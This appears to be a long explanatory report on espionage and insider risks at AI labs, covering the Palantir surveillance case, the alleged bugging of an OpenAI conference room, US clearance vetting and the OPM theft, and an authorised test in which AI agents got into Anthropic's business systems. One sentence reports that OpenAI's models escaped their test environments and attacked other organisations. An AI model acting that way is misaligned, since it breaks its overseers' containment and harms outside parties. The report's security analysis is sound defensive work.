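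There is no reliable count of such operations. Maxwell cites FBI director Kash Patel's figure of 167 arrests for espionage and other counterintelligence offences since President Trump's second term began, 53 per cent more than in the same period under President Biden. The figure covers spying of every kind, and it may have risen because the FBI put more effort into such cases.

### Intimidation and theft

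D'iu told investigators that his handlers had targeted the company because it was helping Ukraine fight Russia. In May 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry had said that Palantir's technology was supporting strikes deep inside Russia. Craig Missakian, the chief federal prosecutor in the district, described the alleged operation as an effort to "target and harass" employees because of that help, and another Justice Department official called it an attempt at intimidation.

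Someone who wants to punish a company, or frighten its staff into leaving, needs the staff to know they are being watched. A thief usually needs to go unnoticed, because an employee who spots a stranger may change passwords or call the police. A company can reduce the motive for theft by making its secrets harder to reach, but that doesn't discourage an attacker who objects to its customers.

Intimidation may not have been the handlers' only aim, or even their main one. According to the affidavit, their instructions were to gather information, and photographing screens unnoticed would not frighten anyone. D'iu may have followed the woman to find out where she lived, then kept going because he was afraid of losing her. The same information could have been used for intimidation or for another purpose.

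| Information | Possible use in theft | Possible use in intimidation |
|---|---|---|
| Home address | Getting close to a person or their devices outside work | Showing the person that they can be found |
| Relatives' names | Reaching the employee through someone they trust | Threatening someone they love |
| Weaknesses | Choosing whom to bribe or befriend | Choosing whom to frighten |
| Daily movements | Learning when work devices leave the office | Making the person feel watched |
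| Photographs of screens | Reading confidential work | Little, unless published to embarrass the company |

An attacker can also pursue both aims at once. The U.S. Department of Justice has charged a Chinese man and a British man with stalking an American resident over the resident's political speech, and with conspiring to smuggle military technology to China. Those allegations are also unproven. A government could be hostile to an AI lab because it supplies an army, and also want the lab's model weights. The lab's security team would not need to know which motive had prompted the surveillance before protecting the people being watched.

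### What would protect staff and their households

Removing home addresses from public sources would slow this kind of surveillance. D'iu allegedly searched online for several employees' addresses, including a senior executive's. A lab could pay for a service that asks data brokers, which collect and sell personal details, to delete those details. The service should cover everyone in the household, because an employee's address is still easy to find if it appears under their partner's name. The service can't remove every old copy of an address, and it doesn't stop someone from following an employee home.

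Families also need to know what to do about an unexpected visitor. An employee's partner or teenage child may answer the door to a delivery driver with the wrong order. Without confirming who lives there, they can say that nobody ordered food. One wrong delivery is no reason to call the police, but if four families reported one in the same month, a lab's security team would have good reason to investigate. The lab would hear about them only if it had given relatives a simple way to report them and told them it didn't mind false alarms.

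The woman whom D'iu allegedly followed called 911 and drove to the police, which got her help and avoided showing him where she lived. Staff should know to do the same as soon as they suspect someone is following them. They shouldn't try to lose the other car first, because a chase could cause a crash. Once they are safe, they should tell the lab, which can warn colleagues about the car and save its camera footage before the system overwrites it.

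A lab also needs a named contact in the local police and the FBI before anything happens. An officer taking a report from a frightened driver may not know that she works on something a foreign government wants, or that the same car has followed her colleagues. The police have to decide when to approach the suspect. Contacting D'iu gave them his explanation but also alerted him, much as Twitter alerted Ali Alzabarah by confronting him. Waiting could have produced more evidence, but it would have left employees exposed to a man who had just chased one of them through a red light. If investigators wait, the lab should at least be able to warn and protect the people at risk.

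Protecting screens is cheaper. A privacy filter, a plastic sheet that darkens a screen when viewed from the side, would block some photographs but not one taken from directly behind. It would be better to keep confidential work off screens in public places. This matters even more at an AI lab, where one visible page of notes could reveal an algorithmic insight. Staff would also be harder to pick out if they took off their company badges before going for coffee.

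Work laptops should encrypt everything they send and should not join unfamiliar networks automatically, so that the wireless equipment collects little of use from the next table. A lab can enforce both settings on devices it manages, but not on an employee's own phone or a partner's tablet, which might be within range if someone left the same equipment outside their home.

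## OpenAI, 2026: a recording device in a conference room

The prosecutors' office that accused Igor D'iu of watching Palantir from cafés and streets also charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025. Prosecutors say that in September 2026, while working there, he tried to record company meetings by hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. He has pleaded not guilty.

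The device was in the office, but prosecutors have also used evidence from Alfozan's personal life, including his wife's chatbot account, his WhatsApp messages and his family's flights.

### The device behind the television

OpenAI staff found the device around 30 September, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI concluded that it had been there for about two days and that its contents were encrypted.

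Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. Alfozan was not authorized to enter it or join those meetings, but security cameras had filmed him nearby on several dates before staff found the device. On 5 October a hidden camera filmed a man looking behind the television. Prosecutors identify him as Alfozan. The FBI arrested Alfozan four days later, and OpenAI fired him.

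The device was a small circuit board with a microphone, a camera and Wi-Fi. *OpenAI's Kazoo-Grade Spying Incident* (Uren, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, gives its retail price as $13.90. Even the amateurs on RAND's scale could afford that, but an outsider would first have had to get into the building.

After the arrest, OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). That statement doesn't cover what people said in the room, and a microphone could pick up an algorithmic insight without anyone taking a file. The encryption would make it hard for OpenAI to check what the device had recorded.

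### A charge about recording

Alfozan faces one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. To convict him, prosecutors must prove that he used a device to record private conversations, or tried to. They don't have to prove that he stole a trade secret or worked for a foreign government, and they have charged him with neither.

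Commenting on the arrest, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, spoke of protecting American technology from foreign threats, and the FBI's director called such work a counterintelligence priority. But prosecutors left the motive open. They wrote in a court filing, quoted in Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), that Alfozan's conduct was criminal whether he wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. They added that "additional serious charges" might follow.

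In a November motion, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), the defence lawyer wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of unregistered work for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to presume their investigation was complete.

Judge Alex Tse refused bail in October because he thought Alfozan might flee, but on 24 November he agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. His remark describes the evidence at the bail stage and does not predict the verdict. Alfozan has to wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. He was to pay half the bond himself, with three old friends guaranteeing the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US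 Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

The next day, prosecutors asked the court to send him back to jail. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that a judge was due to hear the request on 3 December. His lawyer responded that he was obeying every condition of his release, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026).

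### The royal contact and the one-way ticket

Prosecutors say Alfozan was in frequent WhatsApp contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026, most recently on 5 October, the day of the hidden-camera footage. The royal told him about a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia and repeatedly tried to recruit him. In May 2026 the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and Alfozan replied "100", meaning that he agreed. When asked when he would leave OpenAI, he allegedly said he would wait until his stock vested.

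The messages quoted from the filing are about a job, and nobody in them asks for OpenAI's secrets. AI engineers receive many job offers, and it is legal to discuss one with a foreign royal. Prosecutors described payment for information in the Twitter case but have not described any here. Still, an engineer who expects to join a new venture has a reason to want his old employer's plans, even if nobody at the venture has asked for them.

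Alfozan had booked a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, at the start of his parental leave. Investigators also found a list called "Riyadh tasks", which included finding an apartment and finding a job for his wife. The list is better evidence of a planned move than the ticket, since new parents may book one-way because they don't know when they will return. But plenty of people move back home after having a child, and planning to move is not evidence of spying.

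His wife and baby left the United States soon after the arrest. The two sides argued over bail partly on the basis of that departure and of an offer from the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles to pay whatever the court asked, which Tse compared to a blank cheque. The table shows how each side explained the main facts. The defence's point about citizenship comes from 凤凰网's *美法官裁定OpenAI窃听案嫌犯阿尔福赞存在潜逃风险不得保释* (2026), which also summarises The Wall Street Journal.

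| Subject | Prosecutors | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Alfozan's plans | He had a one-way ticket and was preparing to live in Riyadh | He held a green card, was weeks from citizenship and wanted to stay |
| His family's flights | The Saudi government paid for the first tickets, and a Saudi military official booked new ones when that flight was cancelled | The official is a relative by marriage, and his wife left because of a visa problem and planned to return |
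| Work for Saudi Arabia | The investigation is continuing | Prosecutors have found no new evidence of it |

The dispute over the flights shows why family ties are hard to interpret from outside. A military official paying for a suspect's family to leave the country looks like a government helping an agent, but the same official could also be a brother-in-law getting a frightened woman and her baby home, which looks like ordinary kindness.

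Bhutia's *Espionage Comes For AI* adds that Alfozan was listed as a venture partner at a Riyadh investment firm whose partners included a Saudi prince. As Bhutia notes, such links don't prove that Alfozan was acting for a government. A disclosure rule like the ones banks use would at least require employees to declare such a role.

### A chatbot account in his wife's name

Prosecutors say Alfozan did some of his planning in a personal ChatGPT account that belonged to his wife. Shortly before he allegedly hid the device, he is said to have asked how to make a recorder that runs without stopping, how to listen in live and how to encrypt what it picked up.

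An employer can monitor work accounts and managed devices because it owns them and its staff accept monitoring as a condition of the job. It has no right to monitor an account belonging to an employee's wife, who hasn't agreed to it. If she or her husband uses the account on a family computer over the home internet connection, nothing passes through the employer's systems. The same applies to a shared family email address or cloud folder.

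Unusually, OpenAI presumably had the conversations on its own servers, because it runs ChatGPT. But it would have had to suspect the household before it knew where to look, and if it read customers' chats to check on its employees' families, it would lose the trust of its other users. An automatic search for suspicious questions would probably not have helped either, because someone building a device to record birdsong might ask much the same questions.

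It is not clear how investigators obtained the account's history. With a warrant, they can search a suspect's phone or computer, or require a service provider to hand over stored data. Either way, they first need grounds for suspicion, which the device and the camera footage could have provided. Uren notes that the allegation about the account appears in filings separate from the criminal complaint, which is consistent with investigators finding the chats after the arrest but doesn't prove it.

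Using his wife's account might suggest that Alfozan expected someone to check his own, or it might mean only that she was already logged in on the computer he was using. Because the account was shared and the charge is against him alone, prosecutors would also have to show that he typed the questions.

Household accounts can also cause harm by accident. An engineer who pastes code into a partner's chatbot account to get a quick answer has put it somewhere the lab can't see or delete it. Okta lost control of a password in a similar way. A lab can forbid this and block personal logins on its laptops, but it can't see what an employee types on a partner's tablet. The lab has more control over the places an attacker would want to reach. In this case, staff found the device in the room without knowing anything about the chats.

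### Searching for executives' travel plans

Alfozan allegedly did some of his research on OpenAI's own systems, using an AI tool for employees to find internal documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to work out who was most likely to meet Saudi ministers. The allegation is in a court filing described in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters investigation.

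He may have wanted to know about the meetings because of the job he was discussing, or because he hoped to record conversations about them. His interest may also have been innocent, since a Saudi employee might be curious about his company's plans in his own country. But a product engineer would rarely need an executive's travel plans, which show where the executive will be and when. That information matters to the executive's safety as well as to the company's business.

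A tool like this makes employees' existing permissions much more powerful, even if it grants no new ones. In a large company, employees can often open thousands of documents that they would never find by browsing. An AI tool can find the relevant ones in seconds and combine facts from several of them. If the company has been careless about permissions, anyone who can use the tool can easily find information they shouldn't have access to.

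A lab can reduce the risk by limiting access to travel documents to the people who arrange the trips and applying the same limits to the tool. It can also log the questions people ask the tool, as Twitter logged its employees' use of Profile Viewer, and check any unrelated to the person's job. Unlike the ChatGPT account, this tool belonged to the employer, so OpenAI was entitled to monitor its use.

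### Years of warnings from staff

Former employees told Reuters that they were not surprised by the discovery of the device. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that staff had raised security concerns with its leaders and board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some came to believe that managers cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

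Their main complaint was that too many people had access to too much information. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository (a monorepo), and anyone with access could read technical details of projects unrelated to their own work. Its size and complexity may once have discouraged thieves, but an AI agent can now search it for them. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and on GitHub, a code-hosting service.

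OpenAI replied that the monorepo does not contain its model weights, the critical details of its models or all of its code. It said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls. If so, an engineer would need more than access to the monorepo to steal a model, but might still learn something from it about how OpenAI builds its products. OpenAI did not say in its reply how many employees can open the separate stores.

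The five people are anonymous, and some may have left unhappy. But outside researchers have demonstrated part of what the five described. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) reports that a security start-up called Hacktron took less than 72 hours to get from a flaw in OpenAI's public forum to the monorepo. Its researchers took over employees' ChatGPT accounts, one of which gave them access through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They proposed one harmless change to prove they had got in, then stopped without reading the source code. An attacker could use an account like that without recruiting its owner.

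There is other evidence that managers put speed first. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, reports that two employees had warned executives about the security of model tests. Executives answered that the tests had to proceed quickly so that the models could come out on time. Months later, OpenAI's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. This failure to contain software is weak evidence of whether the company could stop a dishonest employee, but in both cases staff say they had warned their managers.

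According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026), OpenAI has since said that a quarter of its product engineers had joined an effort to find and fix weaknesses. It planned another effort with outside researchers and promised to more than quadruple its rewards for reports of critical flaws. It also told Reuters that it now reviews its internal tools regularly and has restricted access to sensitive work. These measures add to the briefings on seduction by foreign spies, although nobody has alleged a romance in this case.

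Tighter access has drawbacks. Reuters reported that the labs' fairly open research culture helps them recruit and encourages new ideas, and that extra controls take up engineers' time. A researcher who has to request permission for every project may never notice that a colleague has already solved the same problem. This is a good reason to leave ordinary code open to staff, but not to let a product engineer look up which executives are going to Riyadh.

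### A clumsy amateur or an easy target?

Uren called the alleged plot "almost comically amateur", and the details support that. A trained intelligence service would probably have supplied a finished device and told its agent not to go back and look at it once someone might be watching. Governments can use amateurs too, as in the Palantir case, but D'iu's handlers allegedly sent him cash, equipment and instructions, and prosecutors have described nothing comparable here. If Alfozan did plant the device, the evidence so far fits a plan of his own better than a government's.

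Bhutia draws a more worrying conclusion, calling the discovery perhaps the first confirmed case of spying inside an AI firm and unlikely to be the last. It is too early to call the case confirmed before a trial, but the worry is reasonable, because an employee with no right to be in the room allegedly got a microphone into it with a cheap board and a few days' research. Someone with better equipment might have gone undetected for longer.

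OpenAI found the device within about two days and had a suspect on camera within a week. It deserves more credit if a routine search, rather than luck, led someone to look behind the television. By 5 October, when the camera recorded the suspect, OpenAI had already found the device and may have left the room accessible to see who came back, so the footage should not count against its door security. If prosecutors are right, security failed on about 28 September, when nobody stopped him from installing the device.

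Hacktron's break-in is stronger evidence of weakness at OpenAI than a single arrest is, and it would remain so even if a jury acquitted Alfozan. One arrest can't show how easy labs are to penetrate, because careless people are more likely to get caught.

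## The US clearance system and the theft of its files in 2015

The US government insists on knowing much more about its employees' families than most companies do. Applicants for a security clearance, the official permission to see classified information, must describe their relatives, partners, debts and foreign friends. In 2015 the government announced that hackers had stolen millions of these descriptions. The clearance system shows how far an employer can go in checking people's private lives for weaknesses, and the risk of storing what it learns.

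### What applicants must disclose

Applicants fill in Standard Form 86, the *Questionnaire for National Security Positions* (2016), from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. The form is 136 pages long, and a serving federal employee who doesn't answer it fully and truthfully can lose their job.

*SF-86 Section 18*, a job board's guide to the form, counts 16 types of relative that applicants must list, including any who have died. According to a U.S. Army checklist, applicants most often forget parents-in-law, stepsiblings and half-siblings. Applicants give each relative's date and place of birth, citizenship and address. For a relative who is a foreign citizen, applicants also describe how often the two are in touch and whether the relative works for a foreign government.

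Spouses and cohabitants have their own section. The Army checklist defines a cohabitant as someone with whom the applicant shares "bonds of affection, obligation, or other commitment", which excludes a flatmate who only splits the rent. OPM warns applicants that investigators may also check federal records on a spouse, a cohabitant and immediate family.

Applicants must also list foreigners outside the family. The question, quoted in *‘Bound by Affection, Influence, or Obligation’*, covers anyone with whom the applicant has had close or continuing contact in the past seven years, if affection, influence, common interests or obligation binds that person to the applicant or the applicant's partner. A husband might therefore have to list his wife's old university friend in Moscow. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most background investigations, tells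 applicants to list a partner's foreign friends only if the applicants themselves have also had close or continuing contact with those friends.

### When a foreign relative counts as a risk

Officials judge the answers against 13 guidelines, which cover subjects such as debt, alcohol, sexual behaviour and foreign influence. The Security Executive Agent (2017), who sets clearance policy for the whole government, issued them as Directive 4. Officials must weigh everything they know about a person, good and bad, and refuse the clearance if they are still in doubt.

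Under the foreign-influence guideline, having a relative abroad does not by itself disqualify an applicant. It becomes a concern if contact with the relative creates a "heightened risk" that someone could exploit, manipulate, pressure or coerce the applicant. Officials must consider which country the relative lives in, including whether it is known for trying to get secrets from Americans. They apply the same heightened-risk test to anyone who shares the applicant's home, whatever that person's citizenship.

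Applicants can answer the concern by showing that they are unlikely ever to have to choose between the relative and the United States, that their American ties are strong enough that they would choose the United States, or that the contact is too casual to matter. It also helps if they promptly reported any foreign contacts, requests or threats, as the rules require.

Suppose two engineers apply for clearances, and each phones their mother, a retired teacher, every Sunday. The engineer whose mother lives in Canada would probably have little trouble. The one whose mother lives in China can't call weekly conversations casual, so he might point to his 20 years in the United States, his house and his American children. These are good reasons to think he would want to resist pressure, but they don't make his mother safer. An official has to guess what he would do if someone threatened her, and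 must refuse him a clearance if doubt remains.

### A refusal in February 2026

A contractor's employee who disagrees with the officials can take the case to an administrative judge at the Defense Department. The department publishes the decisions without the applicants' names. One decision, Foreman (2026), concerns an applicant who submitted his form on 7 September 2023. On 8 August 2025 DCSA sent him a statement of reasons, which listed the government's two concerns, foreign influence and foreign preference, so that he could answer them.

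Foreign preference means acting as if another country's interests came before those of the United States, for example by taking a job with that country's government or hiding a passport it issued. Foreman found that none of the disqualifying conditions for foreign preference applied. But he decided that the applicant had not done enough to answer the concern about foreign influence, and he denied the clearance on 25 February 2026.

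The government therefore did not need to show that the man favoured another country, or that anyone had threatened him. Once the government establishes a foreign-influence concern, the applicant has to overcome it, which is difficult when the concern is about what a foreign government might do in future. The man could ask an appeal board to look for errors in the decision, but the board doesn't accept new evidence.

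Other decisions show that the result does not depend only on whether a country is dangerous. The department's hearing office, DOHA, refused a clearance to someone with ties to Lebanon. But a Department of Defense (2017) decision allowed someone with ties to Afghanistan, where American troops were still at war, to have access to sensitive information.

The applicant in Foreman's case waited almost two and a half years for an answer, including 23 months before he learned what the concerns were. But he received them in writing and could respond to them before a judge. A private employee whose manager moves them off a secret project because of a parent abroad may never learn the reason.

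### Reporting and continuous vetting

Since June 2017, a companion rule, Directive 3, has required people with clearances to report private foreign travel, close relationships with foreigners, and any attempt to blackmail or coerce them. Those with top-secret access must also report a marriage, a new cohabitant, a foreign bank account and unexpected gains of $10,000 or more. Clearance holders are also expected to report some worrying signs in colleagues, such as unexplained wealth.

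The rules give people some reason to be honest. Officials deciding whether someone can keep a clearance must consider whether the person reported the problem voluntarily, and prompt reporting helps someone with foreign contacts. Someone in debt can cite a medical emergency or financial counselling in their favour. But the rules don't guarantee that a person who reports a threat will keep their access.

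The government used to reinvestigate clearance holders at fixed intervals, typically every five years for top-secret access and every ten for secret. Someone could be arrested or run up large debts soon after one check and attract no attention until the next. Under continuous vetting, computers regularly search criminal, financial and other records for everyone enrolled. When a search finds something, staff confirm that it concerns the right person and decide whether to investigate.

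DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026) ended fixed reinvestigations for contractors in April, though they must still submit an updated form every five years. By mid-year, the government had enrolled 78 per cent of the people it intends to cover, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which is in charge of the reforms.

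*Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, another guide from the job board, gives a rate of about 1.13 alerts needing action per 100 people each quarter. At that rate, an AI lab with 2,000 employees would have to look into about 90 alerts a year. Most would probably be unrelated to spying, since an alert may concern an unpaid debt or a drink-driving arrest.

Continuous vetting finds only what someone has recorded in a database the government can search. It would probably miss a foreign account in a relative's name, like the one in Ahmad Abouammo's case, and no database records a threat made to someone's mother over the phone. The government still depends on people to report pressure that comes through a family.

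### The stolen files

The theft affected about 21.5 million people, according to OPM's *Cybersecurity Resource Center*. Of these, 19.7 million had applied for a background investigation, and the other 1.8 million were mostly applicants' spouses and cohabitants. The thieves took everyone's Social Security numbers, which Americans use to prove their identity to banks and employers. They also took 5.6 million people's fingerprints, applicants' usernames and passwords, and investigators' notes from some interviews.

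In a separate but related theft, hackers took the personnel records of 4.2 million current and former federal employees. Most of these employees were also victims of the larger theft, so the two thefts together affected about 22.1 million people.

A House of Representatives committee reported in 2016 that the intruder had logged in with credentials from KeyPoint, a contractor that did background investigations. At the time, OPM was watching a different intruder, whom it expelled in May 2014. The second intruder copied the background files that summer, and OPM did not discover this intrusion until April 2015. LastPass made a similar mistake in 2022, when it dealt with one intrusion while a more damaging one was under way. The committee thought that basic security measures, including a second login step for all staff, could have delayed or even prevented the OPM theft.

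The Japan Times (2015) reported that American officials named China as the leading suspect and that China's foreign ministry dismissed the accusation as "absurd logic". There is no well-documented public case of anyone using the files to blackmail or recruit a clearance holder. But The Washington Post reported in September 2015 that the CIA had withdrawn some officers from the American embassy in Beijing as a precaution. The CIA kept its vetting files separately, so an embassy employee missing from the stolen files might have stood out as a spy.

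### Why a file on families becomes a target

James Comey, then FBI director, described what a thief could learn from his clearance form. "You know every place I've lived since I was 18," he said, as quoted by the privacy association IAPP. He also mentioned his whole family, his foreign travel and his foreign contacts. The Russian handlers in the Palantir case allegedly sent Igor D'iu similar information about employees, but they had to get it one person at a time. The OPM thieves got it for millions of people, many of whom had answered truthfully because lying was a crime.

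The government asks about debts and secrets partly to prevent blackmail, which partly works. An employee who has already told security officials about an affair has less to fear from someone who threatens to report it to them. But the employee's file now records the affair, and someone who steals the file can threaten to tell the employee's husband. Disclosure does even less to protect relatives. A mother in another country is no safer because an American agency knows her address, and she may be in more danger if someone steals it.

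OPM designed its response mainly to deal with identity theft. It offered free monitoring and insurance to applicants, the spouses and cohabitants whose Social Security numbers were stolen, and their children under 18. Other relatives and referees got no free services, because OPM reasoned that the details about them were often available in directories or on social media. This reasoning holds for loan fraud but not for espionage. A spy would want to know that a woman's brother works on nuclear submarines, and a directory that gives her address doesn't reveal that.

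The harm is also hard to undo, because people can't change their fingerprints or who their parents are, as they could a stolen password. Someone who applied for a clearance at 25 in 2014 may still be working on secret projects in the 2040s.

A lab that wants to ask staff about relatives should therefore try not to keep the answers. A security officer could discuss the risk with an engineer in person and record only the date of the conversation. The engineer could keep the relatives' names and phone numbers. This would make it harder for the lab to look for patterns, such as the same official visiting two employees' parents, but a thief who broke into the lab's files would learn very little.

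### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026 a security start-up called Cathedral reached some of Anthropic's staff records in a much smaller intrusion. Four former employees of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, had founded Cathedral a few months earlier. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, explains that Cathedral was testing Anthropic under a programme that lets outside researchers look for flaws and report them.

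Cathedral's AI agents got into Anthropic's internal systems through other companies' software used for work such as administration and sales. They reached meeting records, salaries, job offer details and Slack conversations about advanced models, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Washington Post report. Cathedral wrote in a draft report that ordinary business software could expose even the most advanced organisations, and that American companies should treat the result as a wake-up call.

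Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said it was limited to parts of its sales, human resources and IT systems. It said Cathedral had reached some business contacts and basic account records, but no customer conversations with Claude, AI system code or model weights. A spokesperson said Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Anthropic found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

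The companies also disagree about how Cathedral behaved. Anthropic accused it of exaggerating the danger to national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had followed good research practice and kept its access to data to a minimum. The 12 hours do not include the several days that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral first spent trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software.

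Each company has something to gain from its version. Cathedral sells security tools and has contracts with three federal agencies, while Anthropic needs customers and the government to trust it. The most useful opinion comes from Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, who read the draft report at The Washington Post's request. He thought the researchers had found a serious problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better, although many companies struggle with this.

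The weights were out of reach in this incident, but salaries and job offers could help someone work out which employees might be open to a bribe or a fake recruiter. None of the published accounts mentions information about relatives. However, even a lab that doesn't vet its staff can hold such information, because human resources systems often include emergency contacts and the names of partners and children on the company's health insurance.

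### Official advice for phones, homes and personal accounts

Governments also publish advice for people whose work makes them targets outside the office. Most of it concerns phones, home networks and personal accounts.

| Advice or service | Who it is for | Main measures | How far it covers families |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's phone guidance, 2024 | Senior officials and politicians | Encrypted messaging, security keys, a PIN on the mobile account | Relatives can follow it, but it has no special help for them |
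| NSA's home-network guidance, 2023 | People who work from home | Router updates, separate Wi-Fi networks, weekly restarts | Protects everyone who uses the home network |
| UK account registration | People whose work or public role puts them at high risk | Warnings about attacks on personal accounts | Covers the accounts of the person who signs up |
| UK Personal Internet Protection | The same people | Blocks known harmful websites | Covers the devices of the person who signs up |

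CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued its phone guidance in December 2024, after hackers linked to China broke into American telephone companies. Someone inside a phone company's network may be able to read ordinary text messages, including login codes. CISA therefore advised people to use messaging apps with end-to-end encryption, so that only the sender and recipient can read the messages, and to replace text-message codes with phishing-resistant logins. It also recommended a PIN on the mobile account, which makes it harder for an impostor to have the phone company move the number to a new SIM card.

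The measures cost little, and an engineer's parents could adopt most of them. They would need some help, since CISA wrote for people who have an IT department. A lab could help by giving relatives security keys and paying someone to set them up.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects US government ones, gave broader advice. It told people to keep software and routers up to date and to replace a router when its maker stops supporting it. Updating software would have closed the flaw that exposed the LastPass engineer's computer. The NSA also suggested separate Wi-Fi networks for visitors and for devices such as televisions, so that an infected television can't easily reach a laptop. Weekly restarts can remove malware that is only in a device's temporary memory.

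The NSA also advised against having sensitive conversations near baby monitors, voice assistants and toys that can record. This is the only advice in the table that directly addresses the spoken leaks that worried RAND's experts. Everyone at home has to cooperate, because one person can't secure a router or voice assistant that someone else keeps resetting.

In Britain, people at high risk can register their personal accounts with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which warns them if it learns of an attack on one. These warnings could be more valuable than more advice, because a state agency may see signs of a foreign hacking campaign that neither the victim nor the employer could detect.

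The NCSC considers people high-risk if they have access to, or influence over, information that a foreign state might want. An engineer at a frontier lab could fit that definition, although the centre's examples come from politics, academia, journalism and law. The engineer's husband or father normally would not, because his own work doesn't put him at risk. An attacker could exploit this gap in the service by writing to the husband.

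### How well the clearance system works

Nobody can count the spies the clearance system has kept out. Some never apply because they expect to fail, and officials rarely learn what the people they refuse would have done. The system's failures are easier to identify, since many of the 209 American spies in Herbig's study held clearances.

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994 and passed two lie-detector tests during that time. He paid cash for a $540,000 house, and colleagues accepted his explanation that the money came from his wife's family in Colombia. The story was a good cover because checking it would have meant investigating people in another country.

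Ana Montes was already working for Cuba when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, even though her brother and sister both worked for the FBI. She spied out of conviction and for little money, so a search for debts or unexplained wealth would have found nothing. She passed a lie-detector test in 1994. A colleague reported his suspicions about her in 1996, and an investigator interviewed her but found no proof. The investigator remembered her four years later, when the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent, and she was arrested in 2001.

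These cases came before continuous vetting, which might have flagged Ames's finances but probably not Montes's politics. Jack Teixeira, a young member of the Air National Guard, posted secret documents in an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. His case had little to do with money or foreign contacts, so an automatic search of his bank records would not have helped. An Air Force inquiry found that some of his superiors had known he was looking at intelligence he had no reason to read, but had not reported it properly.

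The Performance Accountability Council, which is in charge of the reforms, rated its own management of risk "Poor" in mid-2026 because planned improvements to continuous vetting were late. It rated its speed "Fair". The fastest 90 per cent of high-risk cases took just under 150 days from start to finish, against a target of 75. To reduce the harm from delays, agencies can let people start work after a preliminary check, which took an average of about 24 days for high-risk jobs.

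DCSA cut its backlog from 259,000 investigations in 2024 to 101,000 in early 2026, but the backlog then rose to 121,000, partly because continuous vetting kept producing alerts for investigators to follow up. This is a drawback of constant monitoring, since each automated alert may take a person hours to investigate.

A new application form and a new computer system for vetting have also been slow to arrive. Federal News Network's *Goodbye SF-86?* (2024) reported that in November 2023 the White House budget office approved a simpler replacement for the form. In the spring of 2026, agencies collected only about 300 of the new forms. The government has been building the computer system since the OPM theft, and the job board's guide puts its further cost up to 2031 at $2.2 billion.

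A lab that took five months to vet every hire would lose good candidates to faster rivals. But it has far fewer people to check than the government does, and it could limit the slowest checks to the few people who can access the model weights.

### What a private employer may not ask

Even if a lab had the time, it couldn't copy the government's questions, because the law limits what private companies may ask their staff. Private companies also can't grant security clearances. Most of the leading American labs are based in California, where state law adds to the federal rules.

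| Subject | Government clearance | Private employer in California |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives abroad | Applicants must list them | Must not use national origin or ancestry against anyone, so the question is legally risky |
| Debts | Officials check credit records regularly | May get a credit report, with consent, only for certain jobs, including some with access to trade secrets |
| Health | Applicants answer questions about some psychological conditions | No medical questions before a job offer; few afterwards |
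| Lie detectors | Some agencies require a test | Federal law bans them in almost all private jobs |
| Personal social media | Officials may read public posts | Must not demand passwords or access, except in some investigations |

Federal law also prohibits employers from asking about the medical history of an employee's family. A foreign intelligence service might use a child's expensive illness as an opening to offer money, but a lab has to wait for the employee to mention the illness. The lab can make that more likely by offering confidential loans or help with medical bills to any employee who asks, without requiring an explanation.

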